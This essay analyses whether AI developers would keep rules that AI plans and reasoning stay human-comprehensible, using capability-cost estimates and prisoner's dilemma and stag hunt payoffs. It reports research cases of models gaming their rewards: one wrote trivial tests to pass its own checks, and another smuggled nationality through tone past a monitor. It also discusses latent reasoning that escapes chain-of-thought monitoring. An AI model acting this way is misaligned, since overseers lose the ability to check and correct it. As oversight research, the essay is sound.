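# Incentives to abandon human-comprehensible AI plans when they cost capability

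## The restriction, its cost and the two games

A comprehensibility restriction is a rule that an AI system may act only on plans, or on reasoning behind plans, that humans can understand. The rule is meant to support oversight. Capable AI systems can find plans that no person would have thought of, and someone who cannot understand a plan has little basis for judging whether it is brilliant or harmful. The restriction blocks such plans, including some that would have worked. Its capability cost is what a developer loses by keeping it, in performance, speed or money.

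The lost capability matters more when developers compete. A company or state that defects by dropping the rule may pull ahead of rivals that show restraint by keeping it. Whether each developer would keep the rule under this pressure depends on how much capability it would lose and what else is at stake. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models that fit this situation. These are the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and they lead to quite different expectations.

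### Where people come into the plan

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* is an essay on how to organise AI systems for large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. In his scheme, some AI models draft many different plans, others criticise the drafts and help people choose, and others carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. One very capable model could fill all of these roles, as long as the plan passes from drafting to execution as a written description that people can read on the way. Drexler calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection, and a comprehensibility restriction makes rejecting them a rule.

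Drexler does not expect the arrangement to reduce capability much. He grants that a single opaque agent may be efficient at narrow, fast tasks like driving or board games, but argues that for large projects, merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would not really make things simpler. If he is right, defection brings little advantage and the strategic problem mostly goes away. One commenter on the essay suspected that closer inspection could show the reverse. Another questioned how much control people gain by choosing among plans, because even a panel that picked one plan out of four billion would convey only 32 bits of information about its preferences, while a serious plan runs to kilobytes. That commenter preferred repeated rounds of feedback.

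A developer can also apply the restriction earlier, while the system is still learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whatever action leads to the largest sum of present and future rewards. It therefore strengthens a manoeuvre that pays off ten steps later, whether or not anyone understands why it paid. MONA takes the future rewards out of the calculation. In a situation *s* the system learns to pick the action *a* with the highest value of

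*r*<sub>I</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sub>A</sub>(*s*, *a*)

where *r*<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and *r*<sub>A</sub> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing how the action turns out. Long plans can still emerge, but the training rewards only steps whose point the overseer can see in advance.

### Better plans that the rule excludes

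A case from physics shows what a developer might give up. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, measures changes in the length of its four-kilometre arms that are smaller than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a physicist who had led the optimisation of its detectors, used AI software to look for better designs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he found the first outputs "really not comprehensible by people". His team cleaned them up but still couldn't understand them. After months of effort, they saw that the software had added a three-kilometre ring to circulate the light before it left the interferometer. The ring probably exploited a theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and no one had tried. Adhikari estimates that the design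 would have made LIGO 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start.

Suppose two laboratories had received that design on the same day, but only one was under a comprehensibility restriction. The unrestricted laboratory could have trusted the simulation and started work. The restricted one would have had to wait those months, and to give up the design if nobody had solved the puzzle. The restriction can therefore delay a capability or rule it out entirely, depending partly on how much effort people put into understanding the design.

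The wider search by Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, suggests that both forms occur. Their software found 50 layouts that beat the planned next-generation LIGO detector in simulation. They did so even after the physicists had tuned that detector's settings for each type of signal, so the advantage came from new arrangements of the parts rather than finer adjustment. The physicists then worked out the principles behind several of the best layouts, but far fewer than all 50.

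Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method, MONA, has the same kind of loss. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

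Unlike Go, most work has no perfect scoring rule. When the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, a strange plan with a high score may be a discovery or a way of gaming the score. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its recorded score rose, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower recorded score but wrote better code. Some of the performance a developer appears to lose by keeping the restriction may therefore never have been real, and an estimate of the lost capability has to exclude it.

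### Following a plan, reading its reasons, checking its results

"Humans can understand it" can mean several things, and rivals who agree on the phrase may have different rules in mind.

In the strict sense, a plan is human-comprehensible if people can see what its steps are and why those steps should lead to the goal. It took Adhikari's team months to reach that point with the ring.

A readable record of the system's reasoning is the system's account of how it arrived at a plan, and it can be fluent yet omit the reason that mattered. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewritten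 applications hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an income barely above expenses as a good sign for a Welsh applicant and as a worry for an otherwise identical English one. A reader could have understood both the rewritten application and the decision without learning that nationality was the cause.

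People can also accept a plan they do not understand if it passes a test. Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them* reports on wireless chips that an AI system laid out in shapes that looked random. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the work, said that people could not really understand them. His team manufactured the chips, and they outperformed existing designs. Many of the system's other designs did not work at all. Testing separated the designs that worked from those that did not, though no one understood either. That is fine when a failure wastes only a chip, but much less reassuring when people can try a plan only once or when the harm would appear long after the test.

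A developer who has dropped the restriction can check plans only by their results. One who keeps readable records but acts on plans that nobody can follow has kept a weaker rule, with its own loss of capability. Rivals making an agreement would need to specify which rule they mean.

### Chain of thought and latent reasoning

In practice, the subject now centres on the readable record because of how current language models work. Many of them write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, explains why this text carries real information. The usual type of language model, the transformer, produces one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the computation runs in one direction through a fixed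 stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Because models first learn from large amounts of human writing, they tend to use words there as people do.

The record may still be incomplete, because some reasoning stays inside the layers. Korbak and colleagues note that a dangerous act which needs little reasoning may leave no trace in the text. They ask developers to measure how well the chain of thought can be monitored, to weigh the result when deciding what to train and release, and to use such monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also write that a developer might accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange for a training method that made the model's behaviour much safer.

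In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps as lists of numbers, its internal states, instead of text. In the systems that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) analyses, the model feeds the internal state from its last position straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. It repeats this a set number of times and then resumes writing. People can read the question and the answer, but nothing in between. The method is attractive because it is efficient. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes it as trading the readable chain for a small number of these states.

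It is unsettled whether the leading developers will give up readable reasoning for more capability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a reason on each side. Putting every step into words discards a massive amount of information, which gives developers an incentive to stop doing it. But early training makes natural language a very good medium for a model to reason in, and switching to a better one would probably take a great deal of further training. Models that reason in latent states instead of words may still be partly readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that researchers can interpret and even steer these states in models of up to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If that held for the largest models, a developer could give up the text and keep some of the oversight.

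Researchers have measured what developers lose by requiring readable reasoning, which is the closest measured substitute for the full restriction. This is practical to measure because researchers can give a model the same task with more or less readable reasoning, then compare scores and computing costs. Testing a rule that covers every plan is much harder because it requires human judges and tasks that actually produce incomprehensible plans. The measurements therefore leave out what a developer loses by rejecting a plan whose written reasons are legible but which nobody can follow.

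Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define the monitorability tax as the extra computing cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable. They expect that moving away from human language might deliver similar performance more cheaply, which they say creates a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each may abandon readability for fear that the others will outcompete it.

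### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Fear of that kind can arise in two different games. In each, two rivals either keep the restriction or defect by dropping it. Game theorists use four letters for a player's possible payoffs: *R* if both keep the restriction, *T* if only that player defects, *S* if only the other defects, and *P* if both defect.

A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the best outcome, given the other player's choice. A pair of choices is an equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium, when each is a best reply to the other.

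In a prisoner's dilemma, the order is *T* above *R* above *P* above *S*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. The numbers in the table are only ranks, from 4 for a player's best result to 1 for its worst. Each cell gives developer A's rank first and developer B's second.

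| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A does better by dropping it (4 against 3). If B drops it, A again does better by dropping it (2 against 1). B is in the same position, so both drop the rule and get their third-best result, although both would have got their second-best by keeping it. Trust does not help, because a developer that was certain its rival would keep the rule would still gain by dropping it.

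In a stag hunt, *R* is higher than *T*, and *P* is higher than *S*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires *R* to be higher than *P*, so that both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The only change from the previous table is that *R* and *T* are swapped.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A drops the rule** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

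Now each player does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual defection. Its name, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

An arrangement is stable when no party gains by being the only one to leave it. Mutual restraint is stable if *R* is larger than *T*, as in the stag hunt, and unstable if *T* is larger, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is stable in both games.

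Rivals may not reach the better equilibrium even though it is stable. In the encyclopedia's example, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting for the stag alone. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to stay or desert can expect 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts the hare. Both hunters may do this, though both would prefer to share the stag, because neither is assured that the other will stay.

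To find out which game a set of rivals is in, an analyst has to answer six questions in order, because each answer helps answer the next.

1. How much does the restriction cost in performance, speed or money?
2. Given that cost, what are *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* for each party, and which game do they make?
3. How bad is it to fall behind, compared with a disaster that would harm every party?
4. Is one party ahead, so that the front-runner and the follower face different payoffs?
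5. How does the choice change when the parties face it repeatedly and can respond to what the other did before?
6. How soon would one party learn that another had dropped the rule?

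## Estimating the capability cost

Nobody has yet measured how much capability a leading AI developer would lose under a full comprehensibility restriction. The evidence consists of experiments on readable reasoning, most of them with small models, and a few informed guesses. An analyst can still estimate a useful range from these, but must first specify the exact rule, because two rules with the same purpose can reduce capability by very different amounts.

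### Which rule to price

One version of the rule bans developers from building models that do long stretches of reasoning in internal states, regardless of what anyone might later learn about those states. Another version sets a standard and lets developers choose how to meet it. Under one standard that AI safety researchers have discussed, a company could use a model internally only if testers, trying hard, could not get it to complete a difficult act of sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could read the chain of thought, inspect the internal states, or do both.

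For the same quality of oversight, the ban sacrifices at least as much capability as the open standard, because a developer working to the open standard can still choose readable text if that sacrifices the least. The size of the difference depends on how good the alternatives to text become. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one built by Anthropic. One part of the tool turns a model's internal state into a plain English description, and another tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt state is close to the original. If such descriptions were reliable enough, a developer could let its model reason in internal states and still meet the open standard. It is too early to assume that they are, because a description might help with reconstruction without being a true account of the model's reasoning.

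The open standard can also reduce capability more than the ban. A model that reasons in text complies with the ban even if the text leaves out important parts of its reasoning. Under the open standard, the developer would have to fix that.

The cost also depends on timing. A company finds out whether a model passes a sabotage test only after training it, and going back to a more readable design then means paying for the training again. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) similarly argues that it is cheaper to stop work on a design that is too hard to monitor early in the research.

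### Absolute cost and position shift

A loss of capability can hurt a developer in two ways, which need separate estimates. The absolute cost, *c*, is the share of value that a developer loses even when every rival keeps the restriction. For example, if the restriction makes all companies that design drugs with AI finish each drug five months later, patients and companies lose five months of benefit, but no company gains an advantage over another.

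The position shift, *a*, is the share of the total value that a sole defector takes from a rival that keeps the restriction. If only one of those companies is five months late, its competitor may get the patent and with it nearly the whole market for the drug. The delay is the same, so *c* is still small, but *a* is now large. The reverse is true of a hospital that uses AI to schedule its own operating theatres. The restriction may raise its running costs, but a neighbouring hospital with a cheaper scheduler will take hardly any of its patients.

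Experiments on models do not measure *a* or *c* directly. They produce test scores, computing costs and running times, which an analyst has to translate into value. Estimating *a* also requires assumptions about how the rivals compete. The distinction matters in the game because a large *c* makes mutual restraint less attractive, while a large *a* makes defecting alone more tempting.

### The price of more readable text

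OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares small models that reason at length with larger ones that reason briefly. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing that varied a hundredfold. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It measured capability as the average share of problems solved on three standard tests, and monitorability as how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a task, across 24 test environments.

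At a given level of capability, a small model reasoning at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one reasoning briefly. A larger model computes more for each piece of text it writes, so it can work out more without writing it down. The small model needed more computing in total to reach its answers, which is one form of the monitorability tax.

A company with spare computing power could instead let the large model reason for longer. Compared with that option, the small model was slightly less capable, which is the other form of the tax, but much easier to monitor.

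OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training tasks. The comparison also ignored how long users have to wait, which could rule out a small model that writes at great length. For the choice between restraint and defection, the main limitation is that every model reasoned in text. The results therefore show what a developer gives up by having more of the reasoning written out, but not how much it would gain by abandoning written reasoning altogether.

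Developers also have a reason to shorten a model's chain of thought, since every word takes computation to generate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortening reduces readability, and how much further training can restore it, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another AI model then graded each chain of thought from 0 to 4, according to whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether an unaided person could follow it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

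The next round of training rewarded chains of thought for carrying more information about the answer that followed. This restored some of the lost readability but made the reasoning somewhat longer.

| Test | Lost readability recovered | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

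On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the saving restored more than half of the lost readability. In mathematics, giving up more than a quarter of the saving restored less than a quarter of the lost readability. A single figure for the loss in capability would hide how much it depends on the task and on how much readability is required. A modest requirement may reduce capability only a little, even where a strict one would reduce it substantially.

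The idea that making a model's output readable can reduce its capability is older than the current reasoning models. In 2024, researchers working on prover-verifier games trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The solutions became easier to follow, but the strong model got fewer problems right than when they trained it for correctness alone. They called the difference a legibility tax. A lower score is not always a real loss, though. In MONA's programming experiment, the restricted model wrote better code, so the restriction improved performance.

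### Written reasoning against latent reasoning

To estimate how much capability a ban on latent reasoning would sacrifice, researchers have to build models that reason in internal states and compare them with models that reason in writing. An early method, Coconut, dates from 2024. *Latent JEPA* (2026) explains the training, which starts from worked solutions in text. Internal states replace the first written steps, then more of them, while the model still has to produce the remaining steps and the answer.

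*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Coconut scored 97.0 percent on a test of flexible, exploratory reasoning, where written reasoning struggled, but failed badly at exact calculation. Written reasoning was clearly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though its accuracy was only 42.9 percent. The proposed explanation is that an internal state can keep several lines of reasoning open at once, whereas writing a step down commits the model to a definite value, which arithmetic requires.

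*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that the chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts was more than 20 percent higher with latent reasoning. When the most common answer counted as the model's answer, latent reasoning was around 3 to 4 percent worse. The restriction would therefore reduce capability more in work where a developer can easily test many candidates, as with the wireless chips, than in work where the developer has to act on one answer.

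There is also some doubt about whether Coconut's internal states do much reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tested this by changing one number in a question so that it had a different answer. It then inserted the model's reasoning for the changed question into the original one and checked which answer came out. The answer followed the inserted reasoning in 97 percent of cases when that reasoning was written text, compared with 7 percent for Coconut and between 28 and 40 percent for the newer latent methods. If the answer hardly depends on the latent reasoning, the efficiency of that reasoning is poor evidence that it could replace text.

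LatentChem, a system for chemistry problems, is a more serious competitor. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentChem* that words are a poor medium for thinking about molecules, whose properties vary continuously. Their system also refers back to its representation of the molecule at each latent step. The comparison with text reasoning was fairly well controlled, because both systems used the same underlying 8-billion-parameter model, the same component for reading molecules and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

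On a benchmark of chemical reasoning, LatentChem won 59.88 percent of its comparisons with written reasoning, excluding ties. Its lead came from open-ended tasks, such as modifying a molecule to improve some property. On tasks with a single correct answer, it won exactly half. Across all four benchmarks, it needed on average 10.84 times fewer reasoning steps and ran 5.96 times faster. The speedup is the better measure of the efficiency lost by staying with text, because step counts leave out some of the computation. A version of Coconut, an older method, adapted to the same chemistry problems won only 32.11 percent of its comparisons with written reasoning, so an estimate based on it would have shown a capability gain from staying with text.

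Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the win rates on the chemical reasoning benchmark fell to about 52 percent. On a test of describing molecules, LatentChem's win rate was 85 percent at the middle size, but only 57 percent for the smaller model and 55 percent for the larger. Latent reasoning stayed slightly ahead overall, but these results don't suggest that its advantage in quality grows with size. The leading general-purpose models are far larger than any of these, and chemistry may be an unusually favourable subject for latent reasoning.

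LatentChem first learned from written solutions, and its reinforcement learning then rewarded properly formatted, valid and correct answers, with no bonus for brevity. During that training it still stopped writing out its reasoning. It began writing again when allowed fewer than six latent steps. Once a design makes latent reasoning available, a developer who wants readable reasoning may have to work to keep it, even if no one decided to give it up.

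Claims of larger savings need more caution. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* covers BDH-CQ, a model from Pathway with 150 million parameters. It solved almost 30 percent of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. Pathway reported that a lightweight OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored slightly higher at roughly 11 times the cost. The comparison is the developer's own, and many other models have scored far higher. The two systems also differ in much more than whether they reason in words, so producing readable text can't explain the whole elevenfold difference in cost.

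### Why latent reasoning might not win

The argument for latent reasoning begins with how little information a word carries. A model that picks each piece of text from 100,000 possibilities passes on at most about 17 bits at a time, while its internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* ("neuralese" is a popular name for latent reasoning) describes how a current model may refine an idea through around 100 layers, compress it into words, and then have to unpack the words before it can continue.

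Training is the main obstacle. When an ordinary transformer learns from existing text, it can process every position in a passage at once, because all the words are already there. If the computation at each position depends on an internal state from the one before, the computer has to process them in order. This is slower, so a developer with a fixed number of months for training gets through less data. Developers can reduce the problem by adding latent reasoning late in training, as Coconut does, or by training on short loops and hoping the model can handle long ones, but for years neither approach worked on large models.

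Models learn to reason in words from human writing, and latent reasoning has no equivalent source of training data. Developers also use readable reasoning to find out why a model failed and to detect misuse, and customers use it to see where their instructions went wrong. A company that switched to latent reasoning would lose these benefits, so its net gain would be smaller than the gain in efficiency.

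The training obstacle has become less important as developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. Models already have to generate their answers one step at a time during reinforcement learning, so a sequential design is at less of a disadvantage.

Recent news has weakened the argument from past failures. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a September 2026 report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. If the report is right, a leading developer has found a less readable design worth using in its most important product.

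That still does not show how large the tax is. Astra's performance also depends on its data, its scale and the rest of its training, so an estimate would need a comparison with a similar model that reasons only in text. To get closer to an estimate, Redwood Research proposes that companies measure how much a design change improves a model's abilities when it writes no reasoning, and compare this with the improvement in its overall abilities. If the first improvement were disproportionately large, the design would probably be enabling more hidden reasoning. Redwood Research also wants companies to explain how they weigh performance against monitorability, and to disclose enough about their architectures for outsiders to assess the result.

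Better designs might reduce the capability cost. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) suggests confining dangerous capabilities and risky strategic reasoning to separate compartments of a model, where a monitor could detect their use. The design is meant to keep this cost low, but the experiments to estimate it are still being planned.

### From an efficiency penalty to months of delay

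Delaney and colleagues think the kind of coordination needed to preserve readable reasoning depends on how large the monitorability tax is relative to the benefit to society. To estimate the tax roughly, they informally asked a mixed group of people in technical AI safety how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. One co-author guessed that developers would probably abandon readable reasoning, despite attempts to coordinate, if the penalty were more than perhaps threefold.

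Both numbers are guesses about future systems, and no experiment has confirmed them. They are still useful as a middling case and a severe one. An analyst can convert them into time to see what they would mean in a race.

The conversion uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how much the current algorithms get out of it. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. After *t* months it has grown by *G*<sup>*t*/12</sup>. A developer that keeps the restriction and needs *m* times as much effective compute for the same result has to wait until that growth equals *m*. Solving for *t* gives

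lag in months = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*G*)

If each year the computing available for training grows fivefold and better algorithms triple what each unit of it achieves, *G* is 15. A threefold penalty is then a lag of about 5 months, and a tenfold penalty is a lag of about 10 months. Both growth rates are assumptions, so the table also shows the lags if one source of growth stops.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at *m* = 1.5 | Lag at *m* = 3 | Lag at *m* = 10 |
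|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (computing and algorithms) | 1.8 months | 4.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 5-fold (computing only) | 3.0 months | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 3-fold (algorithms only) | 4.4 months | 12.0 months | 25.2 months |

Moderate errors in the growth estimate have little effect on the lag. If *G* were half as large, at 7.5, the lag from a threefold penalty would rise from 4.9 months to 6.5. The uncertainty about *m* matters more, because the larger of the two guesses doubles the lag. The formula also assumes that the restricted developer progresses as fast as its rivals once it has fallen behind. If better models speed up AI research, the leader may pull further ahead.

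By one standard, set out in Redwood Research's proposal, an internal model is near the frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. With *G* at 15, a threefold penalty would leave a developer's models five months behind the best public ones, which meets this standard, while a tenfold penalty would leave them ten months behind, which does not.

The choice of *m* can introduce a serious error. The formula uses the extra effective compute required to *train* an equally capable model, but most of the experiments measured the resources required to *run* one. Putting LatentChem's sixfold speed advantage into the formula would give a lag of about 8 months, which has no clear meaning. A model that takes more resources to run may be ready on the same day as its rival, with the loss appearing instead as higher prices or fewer customers served on the same hardware.

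The two costs are connected, though, because a model in reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of answers. Let *s* be the share of a latent model's training compute that goes into generating answers, and let a text-based model need *k* times as much for that part. The training penalty is then

*m* = 1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

Suppose *k* is 6, which assumes that LatentChem's speed advantage would carry over to a large general model. Nobody has shown that it would. If generating answers takes a tenth of the training compute, *m* is 1.5 and the lag is less than 2 months. If it takes half, *m* is 3.5 and the lag is between 5 and 6 months. The effect of the same saving in running costs therefore depends heavily on how developers train their models.

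A lag in months also gives a rough value for *c*. Suppose a drug would earn a steady income until its patent expires ten years from now. If the rule delays every developer by 5 months, each loses 5 of 120 months of income, or about 4 percent. If the delay is 10 months, each loses about 8 percent. This calculation doesn't give a value for *a*, because a lone restrained developer could lose one customer or the entire market from the same 5-month delay.

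All of these estimates measure the capability lost by keeping reasoning readable, so they probably understate the disadvantage of the full restriction. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes from existing research that written steps are often an imperfect report of how a model reached its answer. A developer could therefore accept the whole monitorability tax and still have a plan whose real basis nobody had seen. Under the full restriction, it would also have to wait for people to work the plan out, which took Adhikari's team months for the LIGO design. Growth in computing does not by itself shorten that work, and a developer that had to study many such plans one after another would fall further behind with each.

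## Writing the payoffs and identifying the game

A developer that would lose five months by keeping the comprehensibility restriction may still keep it. The choice depends on what those months are worth, how much of the loss would become a rival's gain, and how dangerous it is to act on plans that nobody understands. An analyst can combine these factors in the four payoffs *R*, *T*, *S* and *P*, whose order determines the game. The following example does this for two equal rivals, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any study, so how the result changes with the numbers matters more than any single result.

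### Four payoffs for two equal rivals

Suppose two developers expect their AI systems to produce a total value of 1, which they would share equally if neither had an advantage. A disaster would leave both with 0. Each wants to maximize its expected payoff, which is its share of the value multiplied by the probability of avoiding a disaster.

If both keep the restriction, the total falls by the absolute cost, *c*, and each gets half of what remains:

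*R* = (1 − *c*)/2

If only one defects, the position shift, *a*, moves from the restrained developer to the defector. Their shares become 1/2 − *a* and 1/2 + *a*, but they receive them only if the defection does not end in disaster. Call the probability of a disaster when one developer defects *d*<sub>1</sub>. The lone defector then gets

*T* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1/2 + *a*)

and the developer that kept the rule gets

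*S* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1/2 − *a*)

If both defect, neither has an advantage and neither pays the absolute cost, but the probability of a disaster is now *d*<sub>2</sub>:

*P* = (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/2

These formulas set the risk of disaster at zero when both developers keep the rule, so *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> measure the risk that defection adds. They also keep the total at 1 when only one developer is restrained, which assumes that the defector produces whatever its rival cannot. They treat a disaster as no worse for a developer than losing its whole share to a competitor, which understates the harm if the disaster would kill people.

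### When each outcome is stable

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when *R* is at least as large as *T*:

(1 − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)/2 + (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)*a*

Moving the terms without *a* to the left and dividing by 1 − *d*<sub>1</sub> gives the largest position shift at which restraint is stable:

*a* ≤ (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) / (2(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>))

The numerator compares the danger the first defection creates, *d*<sub>1</sub>, with the value it saves, *c*. If *c* is larger than *d*<sub>1</sub>, no position shift is small enough to make keeping the rule worthwhile. A developer who thinks that dropping the rule would save 5 percent of the value and add a 2 percent chance of disaster would gain by dropping it, even if doing so took nothing from its rival.

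Mutual defection is an equilibrium when *P* is at least as large as *S*. The same steps give

*a* ≥ (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) / (2(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>))

The numerator here is the extra danger from a second defection. If one defector already creates nearly all of the danger, *d*<sub>2</sub> is barely above *d*<sub>1</sub>, and the other developer has little safety reason to hold back. Even a small position shift will then make it defect too.

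Both developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection only if *c* is smaller than *d*<sub>2</sub>. Otherwise they lose at least as much by following the rule as they would from the danger it removes, so they have no reason to want it.

### Raising the position shift

This example uses *c* = 0.05, *d*<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = 0.35. An absolute cost of 5 percent is close to the share of the ten-year drug patent lost to a five-month delay. The disaster risks are high, so restraint is easier to sustain than it would be if the developer thought defection fairly safe.

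With these numbers, *R* is 0.475 and *P* is 0.325, regardless of the position shift. Mutual restraint is stable up to *a* = 0.20/1.5, or about 0.133. Mutual defection is stable from *a* = 0.10/1.5, or about 0.067, upward. The table shows what happens on either side of these boundaries.

| *a* | *T* | *S* | If the rival keeps the rule | If the rival drops it | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4125 | 0.3375 | Keep | Keep | Restraint is always best |
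| 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Keep | Drop | Stag hunt |
| 0.12 | 0.465 | 0.285 | Keep | Drop | Stag hunt |
| 0.14 | 0.480 | 0.270 | Drop | Drop | Prisoner's dilemma |

When a developer that keeps the rule alone loses 0.05 of the total to its rival, it still does better by keeping the rule. Dropping it too would win back that share but raise the probability of disaster from 25 to 35 percent. At a loss of 0.10 or 0.12, a developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps the rule or drops it. At 0.14, dropping the rule alone yields 0.48, more than the 0.475 from mutual restraint, so both developers drop it.

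The hospital's scheduling system belongs near the top of the table, and the race for a drug patent would fall well beyond its last row. If a lone defector took the entire market, *a* would be 0.5, and mutual restraint would be stable only if *d*<sub>1</sub> were at least 52.5 percent.

Raising the absolute cost lowers the upper boundary but not the lower one. With *c* at 0.08, about what a ten-month delay cost the drug's owner, mutual restraint is stable only up to *a* = 0.113, so the game at *a* = 0.12 becomes a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. With *c* at 0.15, the two boundaries meet at 0.067, so no value of *a* produces a stag hunt. In practice, mutual restraint would probably become unstable sooner than this as *c* rises, because a restriction that removes more capability is also likely to put a lone restrained developer further behind, which raises *a*.

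Above *c* = 0.15, the boundaries cross and the game can become chicken. Suppose *c* is 0.20 and *a* is 0.05. *R* falls to 0.40, so if its rival keeps the rule, a developer does better by dropping it and getting 0.4125. If its rival drops the rule, the developer does better by keeping it, because it gets 0.3375 instead of 0.325. Leaving aside random choices, the stable outcomes are those where one developer keeps the rule and the other drops it, and each would rather be the one that drops it.

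The same two developers, with the same kind of rule, can therefore be in any of four games depending on numbers that people dispute, and each game calls for a different remedy. It is a mistake to assume a prisoner's dilemma just because the situation is called a "race". At *a* = 0.05 the developers need no agreement. At 0.10 they need assurance about each other. At 0.14 assurance is useless, but a penalty on the lone defector would work, and it would only have to exceed 0.005, or half a percent of the total value. Someone who assumed a prisoner's dilemma at 0.10 would look for unnecessary penalties or give up on an agreement that could have held.

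### How sure a developer has to be

In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on what the rival will do, which a developer has to guess. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps the rule. Keeping it too has an expected payoff of

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*

and dropping it has an expected payoff of

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

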